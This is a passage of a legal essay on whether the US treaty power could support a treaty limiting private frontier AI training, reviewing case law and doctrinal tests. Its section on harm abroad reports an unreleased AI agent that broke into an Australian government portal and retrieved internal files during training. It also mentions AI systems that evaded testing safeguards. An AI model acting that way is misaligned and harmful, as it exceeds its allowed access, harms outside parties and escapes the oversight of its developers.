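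Both sides in the fight over the Bricker Amendment agreed that treaties could do more than statutes. Henkin noticed that the fight had put them in odd positions. Defenders of the treaty power, who mostly favored a strong national government, argued that Congress's powers were too narrow to replace the treaty power. Bricker's supporters, many of whom championed the states, insisted that Congress could already carry out all the traditional treaties and that the amendment would stop only the new ones.

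Both sides also tended to accept that a treaty had to be of international concern. Henkin accepted this in 1959, but wrote that people had assumed it "perhaps too lightly" and that no case had tested it. He doubted that international law contained any such rule, since two countries at peace can probably make a binding agreement about anything. He asked why the Constitution should then be stricter. One possible reason was that people wanted an extra safeguard against abuse of the treaty power.

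As he then understood it, the requirement gave the states little protection. He argued that any matter that concerns other nations belongs to the federal government, and that the states control it only until the federal government decides to act, as they do with much local business that Congress could regulate under its commerce power. On this view, Texas could not object to a treaty on AI training by saying that it had always controlled its data centers, because its authority was always subject to a treaty.

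The American Law Institute's Second Restatement adopted the requirement in 1965, but its official comment greatly weakened that requirement. The comment said that matters of international concern usually have both domestic and international effects, and that a matter with domestic effects can still be of international concern. To win under this rule, an AI company would have to show that a ban had no real international side, not merely that it applied to Americans on American soil.

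In the late 1960s, lawyers debating whether the United States should join the new United Nations human rights covenants again assumed that treaties had to be of international concern. Henkin (1969), in *"International Concern" and the Treaty Power of the United States*, said he had made the same assumption a year earlier and was now going beyond it. He had to address an awkward precedent, *Power Authority v. FPC* (1957). The United States and Canada had made a treaty about using the Niagara River for electricity, and the Senate had consented on the condition that only Congress could authorize projects using the American share of the water. The federal appeals court in Washington held that this condition was not part of the treaty, because it was about how Americans make their own laws and did not concern Canada. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment because the dispute had become moot. Henkin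 thought the appeals court was wrong and that its decision did not depend on Hughes's doctrine in any case.

Whatever its legal force, the Niagara decision is still useful to a critic of broad treaties. It is a rare case in which judges examined a single provision of a ratified treaty and refused to treat that provision as a treaty because the other country had no stake in it. In that respect the judges reasoned much as Ramsey would.

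Henkin later led the work on the Third Restatement, which dropped the requirement of international concern in 1987. Its position became the conventional view for a generation. The annotated Constitution that Justia publishes is less blunt but gives a challenger no more encouragement. It notes that some Supreme Court opinions seem to limit treaties to matters of international concern, but says the idea is elastic and the subjects of treaties have constantly expanded.

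The American Law Institute's Fourth Restatement covers treaties again. Its *Proposed Overall Table of Contents* (2024) lists thirteen sections on treaties in American law. Section 312 is titled "Relationship of Treaty Power to Federalism," and no section title refers to the subjects a treaty may cover. The choice of topic is understandable, since the Institute's *The Foreign Relations Law of the United States* lists Bradley and Swaine among the three reporters for treaties, and both had argued earlier that federalism should constrain the treaty power. But a rule about federalism would not settle the issue that divides Rappaport, Ramsey and Hollis, and courts would not have to follow it because a restatement is only persuasive authority.

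### A treaty about a state's own citizens

Suppose the United States and thirty other countries promise not to sentence anyone to life in prison for a crime committed before the age of 18. An American judge would then have to give an American teenager a shorter sentence for a crime against another American, even though nothing in the case crosses a border.

The treaty fails Rappaport's test as he applied it, because the other countries' only concern is for people who are not their own. It is less clear that history supports him. In the 1803 treaty for the purchase of Louisiana, the United States promised France that it would protect the inhabitants' liberty, property and religion and admit them as soon as possible to the rights of American citizens. France thus obtained promises about how the United States would treat people who were about to become Americans. Rappaport could answer that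 they were French subjects when the treaty was made and that transfers of territory are a traditional subject of treaties. Still, this is close to the kind of early treaty that he said would count against him.

The objective test can also give different answers depending on how a lawyer describes the subject. A ban on child labor can be described as a rule about a country's own children or, because it affects the price of exports, as a rule about trade, which is a traditional treaty subject. The United States might then be able to make the treaty if its preamble mentioned cheap textiles but not if it mentioned childhood. A court would need some way to identify a treaty's real subject, and Rappaport didn't provide one.

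Under Ramsey's test, the sentencing treaty is valid if the other countries really care about American sentences. He gives two reasons they might. The United States has long made other countries' human rights part of its foreign policy, and some policymakers believe that countries that respect rights are less likely to threaten one another. A court wouldn't have to decide whether that belief is right.

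Hollis would look at what the governments and the Senate did. Thirty-one countries negotiated the treaty, so they believed its subject was suitable. The Senate might agree only in part. For example, when it consented to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it reserved the right to impose the death penalty for crimes committed by minors. On Hollis's view, human rights were by then an accepted subject of American treaties, and the Senate withheld the part it was not prepared to settle internationally.

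So only the objective test clearly threatens treaties of this kind. An AI company would prefer that test, since a ban on private training would also govern what Americans do at home.

### How far courts defer to the President and the Senate

Lower courts have shown little interest in questioning a treaty's subject. In 2012 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Bond's conviction. A Heritage Foundation paper criticized the ruling for leaving judges almost nothing to ask except whether the President and the Senate had followed the procedure in Article II, and dismissed the court's remarks about "core" treaty subjects as undefined.

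*United States v. Wang Kun Lue* (1998) is more relevant because the defendant challenged the treaty itself. The case concerned a plot to kidnap a man in New York for ransom, and the Second Circuit upheld the federal hostage-taking law, which Congress had passed to carry out a 1979 convention. The judges accepted that the treaty power must have outer limits but did not say what they were. They found the convention well within those limits because terrorists take hostages and countries have always cared how their nationals are treated abroad. The judges did examine the treaty's subject, but only briefly and with a strong inclination to trust the President.

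Most of the recent decisions concern a law that punishes Americans who sexually abuse children while living or traveling abroad. The treaty behind it, an optional protocol to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, requires countries to criminalize child prostitution and child pornography. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Park* (2019), an American teaching English in Vietnam argued that the treaty did not cover his alleged conduct because no money had changed hands.

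The court asked only whether the law was "rationally related" to carrying out the treaty. If Congress has chosen a means that is useful for that purpose, Congress alone decides how closely the means fits the purpose. The judges agreed that the treaty does not address abuse without payment. But they thought Congress could reasonably fear that a gap in the law would attract offenders to other countries, and that payments to children are often disguised and hard to prove. They also relied on the treaty's statement that its list of crimes was a minimum, which they called "a floor, not a ceiling," a phrase from an earlier case on torture.

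In *United States v. Rife* (2022), the Sixth Circuit upheld the same law for an American who had abused two girls in Cambodia. It rejected the government's argument that Congress's power over foreign commerce covered the case, so only the treaty supported the conviction. Judge Raymond Kethledge wrote that the court reached this result "based on Supreme Court precedent alone." Lower courts have to follow *Missouri v. Holland* whether or not they agree with it, and his wording suggests that some judges would like the Supreme Court to reconsider it.

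In *United States v. Clay* (2025), the Third Circuit relied on both the treaty power and the commerce power to uphold the law as applied to an American living in Haiti. In interstate commerce cases, the Supreme Court has refused to let Congress regulate local conduct based on a long chain of guesses about its eventual effects. The Third Circuit held that this restriction does not apply when Congress carries out a treaty. That could matter for Design C, the wide ban on small training runs and research, because the path from a student's experiment to a danger abroad has several steps. However, the Third Circuit also said that Congress can't defend a doubtful law by pointing to a treaty only tangentially related to it.

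A government lawyer defending an AI treaty would cite all these cases, but *Park*, *Rife* and *Clay* are weaker support than they seem. In *Park*, the D.C. Circuit said that Congress's power depended on the treaty itself being legitimate, but the defendant had not argued otherwise, and the court called the protocol "a treaty of unchallenged validity." The court deferred to Congress about whether the statute fit the treaty, and had no need to defer to the President and the Senate about whether the treaty's subject was international. The crimes also took place in foreign countries against children who lived there, which makes them international in a way that a computation in a Texas data center is not.

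One trial court reached the opposite result on domestic conduct. In *United States v. Nagarwala*, prosecutors charged an emergency room doctor and others under a federal law against female genital mutilation after procedures on nine girls. The judge held that neither the commerce power nor the power to implement treaties supported the law. According to *Department of Justice Declines to Defend the Constitutionality of a Statute* (2020), the Justice Department appealed, but the Sixth Circuit dismissed the appeal in September 2019, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning. The treaty at issue, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, is general and does not mention the practice. A treaty that banned training runs above a stated number of operations would be far more specific, and a judge could not easily find that the statute implementing it departed from its terms.

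Judges have no good way to measure how much Beijing worries about American data centers, while the President has diplomats and intelligence agencies to do it. A court that gets this wrong could leave the United States in breach of a promise for which another country gave something in return. But the limit on the treaty power is supposed to restrain the President and the Senate, and it cannot do so if their word settles the matter. A reasonable compromise, which no court has announced as a rule, would be for judges to defer on facts, such as how dangerous a technology is or what another government wants, and to decide for themselves what the Constitution means by a treaty.

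### What each test requires a court to know about frontier AI

Suppose that a company challenges Design A, under which the United States, China and others each ban large private training runs at home.

Under Rappaport's test, a court would first have to decide whether conduct inside one country can count as a dealing between nations because of the danger it creates in another. His comparison with free speech suggests that it can, if the danger is real, because he distinguished what people care about from what harms them. The court would then need to know whether a system trained in Texas could seriously harm people in China, and whether China could protect itself without an American promise. It would also need to know roughly how much compute it takes to train such a system, since a cap far below that level would restrict many training runs that threaten nobody abroad.

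Experts disagree about most of these facts, and a judge is poorly placed to settle them. If courts applied the objective test without deferring on them, a single court could cancel the American part of the treaty because it found the fear of frontier AI exaggerated, even if every government involved sincerely held that fear. Courts do not normally review arms-control treaties this way.

Under Ramsey's test, the court would need to know whether the other governments care what American companies train, not whether the danger is real. It could look at what those governments asked for and what they gave up. If China restricted its own leading companies and admitted foreign inspectors in return for the American ban, that would be strong evidence that it cares. Design D, in which a state with no stake in AI gives nothing for the American promise, would fail for lack of such evidence.

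Ramsey's test would not exclude an unattractive motive. A government that wants the ban because it is losing the AI race is genuinely concerned about American training runs. Alito's word "legitimate" might exclude that motive, but Ramsey's account of a treaty does not include that word.

Ramsey did not say whether each provision of a treaty must concern the other party. If each must, the negotiating record would be important for Design C. Suppose China insisted on covering small runs because it feared companies would split large projects into pieces. The ban on small runs would then concern China. If American officials had instead added the ban to a draft that China was already willing to sign, a company could argue that the ban concerned only the United States.

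On Hollis's view, the signatures, the Senate's vote and the implementing statute would be most of the evidence that the subject is international. The court would still have to consider the particular case, as the justices did in *Bond*. It could accept that the governments regard frontier training as an international matter but doubt that anyone meant to cover a hospital's small diagnostic model. That doubt would be much harder to justify if the treaty named such models expressly.

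His test also makes timing important. A ban that governments would have thought an absurd treaty subject in 2015 could become an ordinary one after a few years of negotiations and a serious accident. The belief could also fade if frontier AI turned out to be less dangerous than expected, and Hollis does not explain what would happen to a treaty already in force. Ramsey's test raises the same difficulty, because a partner's concern at signing may not last. Under Rappaport's test, a change of opinion would not matter unless the danger had changed.

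## What is international about a private training run

Whichever test a court adopted, the government would have to point to a nexus, meaning a connection between a private training run in the United States and US relations with other countries. It could offer four. A system built in one country can do harm in another. Chips and finished models cross borders. One country's restraint achieves little while its rivals carry on. And governments have started dealing with one another about AI. A court might accept some of these and reject others, and some of them support only a treaty narrower than a ban on training.

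### Harm abroad

The comparison with pollution works for AI only if frontier systems can do serious damage in other countries, and if training them, not only their later use, can cause that damage. A company would dispute the second condition, arguing that a new model on a disk hurts nobody, so a treaty may cover the release or use of dangerous systems but not their creation.

An incident in Australia makes that harder to say. Early on June 19, 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by browsing websites and running programs) broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent belonged to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it had just failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to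 do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company's account that the task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the agent struggled to get the figure, it found a way into the portal, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

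The system was an experimental model that OpenAI had not released and never meant to release, and it lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products. OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation." An unreleased model can cause such an incident because training no longer consists only of adjusting numbers against stored text. In the later stages, developers give a model tasks, let it try them, and adjust it according to how well it does. If the tasks need the live internet, the unfinished model acts on other people's computers during training.

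The company challenging the treaty still has a good argument that the internet connection caused the harm. OpenAI has since added controls to block live internet access. A treaty that required every developer to do the same would address Australia's complaint and leave the training lawful. The harm was also modest, and it depended on a flaw in an Australian server that the Australian government could fix by itself.

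But a nexus only has to connect the subject to another country, not show that a ban is the mildest remedy. In *Missouri v. Holland*, the Court did not ask whether a shorter closed season would have protected the birds. The events also show how little Australia could do alone. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed an address that the public uses to report security flaws. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, responding three months after the incident, called the situation "unacceptable," ordered an urgent review and asked whether to refer the matter to the police.

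The breach is good evidence for a treaty on how companies train their systems, with rules on isolation and on prompt warnings to other governments. It is weaker evidence for Design A, the reciprocal ban on private runs above a compute threshold, because a smaller model with the same internet access might have done the same thing. The case for a ban also depends on the claim that some systems will be too capable for their developers to contain. That claim is a prediction, but if a company disputed it, the government might quote the company's own chief executive in reply. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that "we could lose control of the future to AI." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly.

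### Chips, models and services that cross borders

Much of what goes into a training run comes from abroad. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points out that one company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company builds, and mostly to the designs of the American firm Nvidia. (Andrea Miotti co-authored the 2023 consortium proposal and now runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) The run produces a file of parameters that anyone who has it can copy, and companies sell access to the resulting models around the world.

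The US government already treats this traffic as a matter of foreign policy. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent. Miotti writes that the administration had earlier used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and that the company then had to disable both. If so, the government treats a foreigner's use of an American model as something like an export.

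But all of this happens before or after a training run. The run itself is not in transit between countries, unlike the migrating birds Thomas discusses. A workshop may import cotton and export shirts, but the sewing happens in one place, and a treaty on trade in cotton or shirts wouldn't have to regulate it. Likewise, a treaty could control chip sales and foreign access to models while leaving a company free to train a system for American customers only.

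The government would reply that a model can easily cross borders. Customs officers can stop physical goods, but a thief or a careless employee can send a model's files anywhere, and some developers publish theirs on purpose. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone may download. If a Chinese company released a dangerous model this way, Americans could have it the same day. The United States therefore has reason to care about training in China, and China may promise to restrict its training runs only if the United States makes a similar promise.

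The argument from movement across borders is weaker for closed American models, whose owners have strong reasons to guard them. Movement also matters only if the escaped system would be dangerous. It helps explain how harm gets abroad, but it adds little as a separate ground.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

Holmes thought that only national action "in concert with that of another power" could protect the birds. Supporters of Design A would say the same about frontier AI, because the United States needs promises from other states and won't get them without making one itself.

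Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives some idea of how much the effect of one country's limits on AI training depends on what other countries do. He imagines a cap on training compute accepted by the NATO countries and China, and takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, if the United States stopped alone and China continued at its present speed, the American lead would be gone in about seven months. A country outside the treaty could also catch up quickly once it had the chips, since the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months. Finke therefore recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, so that they can stay ahead of such a country.

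Finke also suggests that a non-member's realistic chance of overtaking the members could be a fundamental change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international agreement on how treaties work. The Convention lets a state leave a treaty on this ground only under narrow conditions, including that the lost circumstances were "an essential basis of the consent" to it. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law. If Finke is right, the rivals' restraint is the reason for the American promise, not an extra benefit.

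Voluntary restraint seems unlikely to replace a treaty. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. It also reports that both companies had released new models in the week since their leaders first called for a slower pace.

But a government may want a competitor to stop either because the competitor's project threatens its people or because stopping alone would cost its own industry money. Holmes's argument was about protecting people. The argument about money applies to nearly every rule that raises costs. People argued, for example, that a country that kept children out of its mills would lose trade to countries that didn't. A company would say that the AI race is also about money, and it could quote President Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September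 that "we're leading now over China by a lot" and meant to keep it that way.

American officials, however, don't keep safety and competition apart. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the lead of American AI companies the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He was making a safety argument that treats the progress of private companies in each country as a threat or a protection to the other. Even so, a court would need evidence of danger before it could tell Design A from a pact to limit competition. Reciprocity alone shows only that the parties exchanged promises, as the United States and Canada would if each promised to protect its own quail.

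### What governments did in 2026

A court might also consider whether national governments treat a subject as a matter for dealings between them. That would be some evidence that it is one, though Rappaport would give it little weight. Governments often treated frontier AI this way in the autumn of 2026.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on September 21 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international body to oversee it. The text of the call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), mentions capable AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The leaders were thus already concerned with what a system might do while its developer was still testing it. Australia signed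 the call, and its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the Medicare breach in a UN speech the same week, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

Two days after the leaders' call, the Security Council held a session on AI at France's request. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that the world must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

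Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington that week and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War hotline. The two official texts are almost identical except for one term, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," while the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean that the two governments were discussing the superhuman systems that Scher and colleagues want to prevent. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. In November Bessent said its purpose was to let each side promptly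 warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also mentions an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not describe its terms. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The two leaders are due to meet a fourth time in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

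This record supports a treaty on AI incidents or military AI much better than it supports Design A. None of the published terms limits what a private company may train. The Shenzhen understanding concerns the conduct of armed forces, which nobody doubts a treaty may address. A subject's appearance on a summit agenda is weak evidence that a treaty may regulate it. The Shenzhen talks also covered Chinese purchases of American farm products, and few people would conclude from this that a treaty may regulate how Iowa farmers plant. The incident channel helps the government most because, if the Medicare breach is typical, some of the incidents that Washington would have to report will begin inside a private company's training program.

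The company could add that the American government opposed international control. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes Trump telling the General Assembly on September 22 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI. At the Security Council the next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure."

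These statements bear more on whether the United States wanted a treaty in 2026 than on whether it may make one. Governments often refuse to negotiate about things that are plainly fit for negotiation, such as the size of their navies. Trump's reasons were that regulation would stifle growth and that the country was ahead of China. Neither implies that AI is a purely domestic matter, and the second suggests the opposite. He also did not reject all dealings on the subject, since the White House announced the dialogue with Beijing later that week.

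### Steel, schooling and frontier AI

Taken together, these grounds may cover too much, because almost any industry has effects and rivals abroad. Cheap steel exports, for example, close foreign mills, and blast furnaces warm other countries' climates. Ore and finished metal cross borders, no government wants to cut its output alone, and trade ministers have argued about steel for decades. Schooling fits almost as easily. A country that trains more engineers may overtake its neighbors, and one that teaches children to hate its neighbors may eventually attack them. Students and teachers move between countries, and governments compare exam results and worry about falling behind.

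If such facts were enough, the United States could agree with Germany on the output of each mill in Indiana, or with Japan on what children in Ohio learn in mathematics. Thomas's limit would then exclude no more than Bradley expected. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about Congress's domestic power in *United States v. Lopez* (1995). The government had defended a federal ban on guns near schools partly by arguing that violence harms education and that poor education harms the national economy. The Court rejected this reasoning because it would have left Congress free to regulate almost anything. A court that wanted a real limit on treaty subjects would need some way to reject arguments that rely on a similar chain of effects.

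The gravity of a harm doesn't make its subject international. Heart disease kills huge numbers of people in every country, but one country's cases don't cause another's, and a treaty on the American diet would not become a dealing between nations because the death toll is high. Gravity isn't necessary either, since governments make treaties about postal rates and nobody thinks these are invalid because the stakes are low. A test that required grave harm abroad would help to exclude exam results, and frontier AI would pass it if Altman and Amodei are right about the danger. But gravity can at most help a judge who is already satisfied that harm crosses the border decide whether that harm justifies regulating private conduct at home.

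A requirement of joint action works better, provided it means more than that a policy would go more smoothly with partners, which is true of minimum wages. A court could ask whether the affected country can protect itself at its own border or by its own laws. A country can respond to foreign steel prices with a tariff on imports, but no tariff will keep another country's furnace emissions out of its air. A treaty could therefore limit emissions from steel furnaces but not divide up the steel market or fix the length of a shift. This result seems sensible. The test also excludes most of schooling, since each country can teach its own children as it likes whatever its neighbors do.

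Whether frontier AI passes this test depends on which harm the treaty is meant to prevent. A treaty to prevent job losses would fail, but one aimed at a foreign system that its developers had lost control of, or one that helped design a biological weapon, would probably pass. The Medicare breach falls in between. Australia could have closed the hole in its server, but no government can find every hole in every server, and an agent that tries thousands of servers needs only one hole. Under this test, Design A would therefore depend on whether a court believed in dangers larger than the one Australia faced.

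Requiring joint action also has a weakness, because judges would have to decide what another country could have managed alone. A foreign government might resent an American court saying it should have had better cybersecurity. Still, this question is narrower than whether a subject is "international," and evidence can help answer it.

Supporters of a ban sometimes answer the charge that they would regulate everything by pointing to a compute threshold. A threshold does exempt students and hospitals, but it doesn't make the training runs above it a matter of international concern. Similarly, limiting a treaty to steel mills that produce more than a million tons a year wouldn't make those mills any more international. A threshold helps show that the subject is international only if it roughly marks where the danger to other countries begins. A limit of 10^24 FLOP doesn't do that very well,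 because dozens of ordinary models had already passed it by mid-2025. If the parties had to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved, the treaty would also eventually cover students.

### Designs A and B under the three tests

Under Rappaport's objective test, the speeches and summits of 2026 would count only as evidence about facts. The government would have to defend Design A by combining harm abroad with the need for joint action, and it could now show that a system in training had broken into another state's computers. The company would answer that rules on isolation, security and exports would deal with everything that had already happened. A court that deferred to the President about future dangers would probably uphold the treaty, because the test doesn't ask whether a milder treaty would have been enough, but a court that decided the facts for itself could rule either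 way.

Ramsey would ask whether the subject genuinely concerns the parties. China's record here is mixed. It agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel, but Fu told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology and warned against powers seeking "digital hegemony." That sounds more like a concern about access to AI than about American training runs. If China accepted a cap in return for an American one, that would still be stronger evidence of its concern about those runs than any speech.

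Australia is the more awkward case for Ramsey. Suppose the United States promised Australia alone to ban large private training runs, and Australia, which has no frontier developers to restrain, promised only to share information about cyberattacks. This differs from Design D, the ban agreed with a nominal partner, because Australia has a real stake: an American company's model has already been inside an Australian government server. The treaty would fail any test that required reciprocal restraint, but it seems Ramsey would have to accept it. To reject it, a court would have to say that one hacked statistics portal is too small a concern to support a ban on a whole industry, and Ramsey's test, as he states it, doesn't measure the size of a concern.

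Hollis's test depends on a belief shared by those responsible for a treaty. At the end of 2026, the governments that matter most shared a belief that AI incidents and military AI call for some international arrangement, but they had no such shared belief about limits on private training. No court would see Design A, however, unless they had since come to share one. The company could still cite Trump and Kratsios to show that the belief was new, though Hollis wouldn't consider that a defect.

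The doubt about Design B, the consortium monopoly, is that it excludes American companies from the work. If the consortium can train large systems safely, large training runs are not always too dangerous to allow, and a company could ask why it may not do the same under the same inspectors. Harm abroad does little to justify the exclusion. Reciprocity is a better justification, because China would hardly accept a cap that left an American company as the only lawful frontier developer, and the United States would hardly accept one that favored a Chinese company. Joint ownership might be the only arrangement that neither government feared.

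That would satisfy Ramsey, since each party would care a great deal about who owned the developer. Under the objective test, a judge might suspect that the monopoly existed to divide up a profitable business, like a treaty on steel market shares, and might ask for proof that the safety aims required it. Under Hollis's test, the events of 2026 give Design B the least support. Kratsios objected specifically to new global governance structures, and Fu warned countries against "banding together" in technology cliques. China could easily describe a consortium it hadn't joined as such a clique.

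## Earlier treaties that restrict private production at home

Treaties that the Senate has approved are better evidence of what the United States may promise than speeches and summits are. Several of these treaties affect what private people and companies may make in the United States. The United States is a party to all five treaties in this table.

| Treaty | Effect on private production in the United States | Main federal statute |
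|---|---|---|
| Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961) | Listed drugs only for medical and scientific purposes | Controlled Substances Act (1970) |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | No limit on production, but conditions on nuclear exports | Atomic Energy Act (1954), with export rules added in 1978 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No germs or toxins in types or amounts that lack a peaceful purpose | Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 |
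| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Falling caps, then a near-total ban, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Clean Air Act amendments (1990) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | No chemical weapons, plus reports and inspections for parts of the chemical industry | Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act (1998) |

A company opposing an AI treaty would try to dismiss these five treaties as precedents by arguing that some concern weapons, that one hardly limits American producers, and that Congress often acted before the treaty or could have acted without it. Each objection is true of some of the five.

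### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches furthest into private business. Besides imposing the duty behind Carol Anne Bond's prosecution, it regulates companies that have nothing to do with weapons. Under Article VI of the treaty text in the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament's *CWC*, governments must ensure that anyone who makes toxic chemicals does so only for permitted purposes. They must also report every year on the relevant chemicals and plants and admit international inspectors. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents. With minor exceptions, each country may make these at only one small plant, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

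The Senate knew how far the Chemical Weapons Convention reached into private industry when it consented to the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service report on *Bond*, opponents objected that inspectors from rival countries could learn American companies' trade secrets, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the Convention's constitutional implications. In 1996 the White House withdrew the treaty on the day of the scheduled vote because, one opponent recalled, it was short of the 67 senators it needed. When the Senate consented in 1997, it attached pages of conditions, none of them about the duty to punish private people. Its version of the implementing bill made the federal government liable for property that companies lost through inspections. A treaty that put Chinese inspectors in American data centers would probably raise the same objection and perhaps lead to the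 same compromise.

The *Chemical Weapons* chapter of the U.S. Code applies to anyone who makes or possesses such a weapon in the United States, and prosecutors need not show any effect on interstate commerce. When Bond challenged the statute, the Third Circuit held that the Convention fell "comfortably" within the treaty power because countries have an obvious reason to cooperate against weapons this destructive. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the Convention was within the treaty power, though Justice Alito accepted that its core was.

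The Biological Weapons Convention also requires each party to prevent people on its territory from making the weapons, but it has no inspectors. Biological weapons were an international concern for much the same reason, since germs spread and other countries fear a hidden stockpile. Congress passed the criminal statute in 1990, fifteen years after the treaty came into force. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022) makes it a crime to possess a germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Congress added that it did not intend to restrict peaceful research.

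The leading challenge to that statute is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Le* (2018). Cheng Le tried to buy ricin, a poison made from castor beans, on the dark web and told the seller, who worked undercover for the FBI, that he had buyers lining up. He argued, as Bond had, that helping with one murder was a local crime. The court disagreed and placed his conduct within the treaty's "core concerns." But it upheld the statute under Congress's commerce power, because poisons are goods with an interstate market, so it did not need to decide whether the treaty power would have been enough.

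An AI company would emphasize that both weapons treaties leave peaceful work alone, while Design A would restrict it. The chemical treaty even describes peaceful production as a right and directs governments not to hamper economic or technological development.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the weakest of the five precedents, though people who propose AI treaties often invoke it, as Belfield did in the title of his paper. Most of its members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection of their nuclear industries. The United States, one of five countries with recognized arsenals, instead promises not to help other countries get the weapons and not to export nuclear material to countries without arsenals unless inspectors can track it. The treaty does not stop an American company from enriching uranium at home. Federal law prohibits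 that without a license, and Congress first outlawed the private manufacture of atomic weapons in 1946, more than twenty years before the treaty.

The concession the United States made to win support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty is more useful to the government. Countries with growing nuclear industries worried that inspections would put them at a disadvantage against American competitors, so in 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the same International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. The Senate approved the resulting agreement in 1980 and a broader one in 2004. Private American plants are therefore open to international inspection by treaty, partly because foreign companies wanted equal treatment. Finke calls the level of international control that the treaty's members accepted unprecedented for a voluntary agreement.

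No court seems to have had to decide whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty is within the treaty power. The closest case is *United States v. Ryan* (2019), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, about a man who tried to buy a lethal dose of polonium-210. The judge upheld a 2015 nuclear terrorism statute under the commerce power. As an alternative ground, he held that the statute carried out a nuclear terrorism treaty, whose wording it follows. But the defendant hadn't disputed the treaty's validity.

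### Poppies

The treaties on narcotics and ozone resemble an AI treaty more closely, because they restrict goods that have ordinary buyers.

International drug control began with the Opium Convention of 1912, whose parties promised to pass effective laws on the production and distribution of raw opium. A 1931 treaty limited the manufacture of narcotics to what the world needed for medicine and science. The Single Convention of 1961 replaced most of these agreements and kept the limit to medical and scientific use. Drug production was an international subject because opium from one country supplied addicts in others, so strict laws in one country did little good if production continued elsewhere.

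Congress was slow to rely on the treaty power. The Harrison Act of 1914 was written as a tax law. Prosecutors used it against a doctor accused of conspiring to put morphine in an addict's possession, and they argued that the Act's real purpose was to carry out the 1912 treaty. In *United States v. Jin Fuey Moy* (1916), the U.S. Supreme Court read the Act narrowly to avoid the constitutional question. Justice Holmes, who wrote *Missouri v. Holland* four years later, pointed out that the statute "does not purport to be in execution of a treaty" and that the treaty had not required the ban on possession. Drafters of an AI statute would be wise to name the treaty and stay close to its terms.

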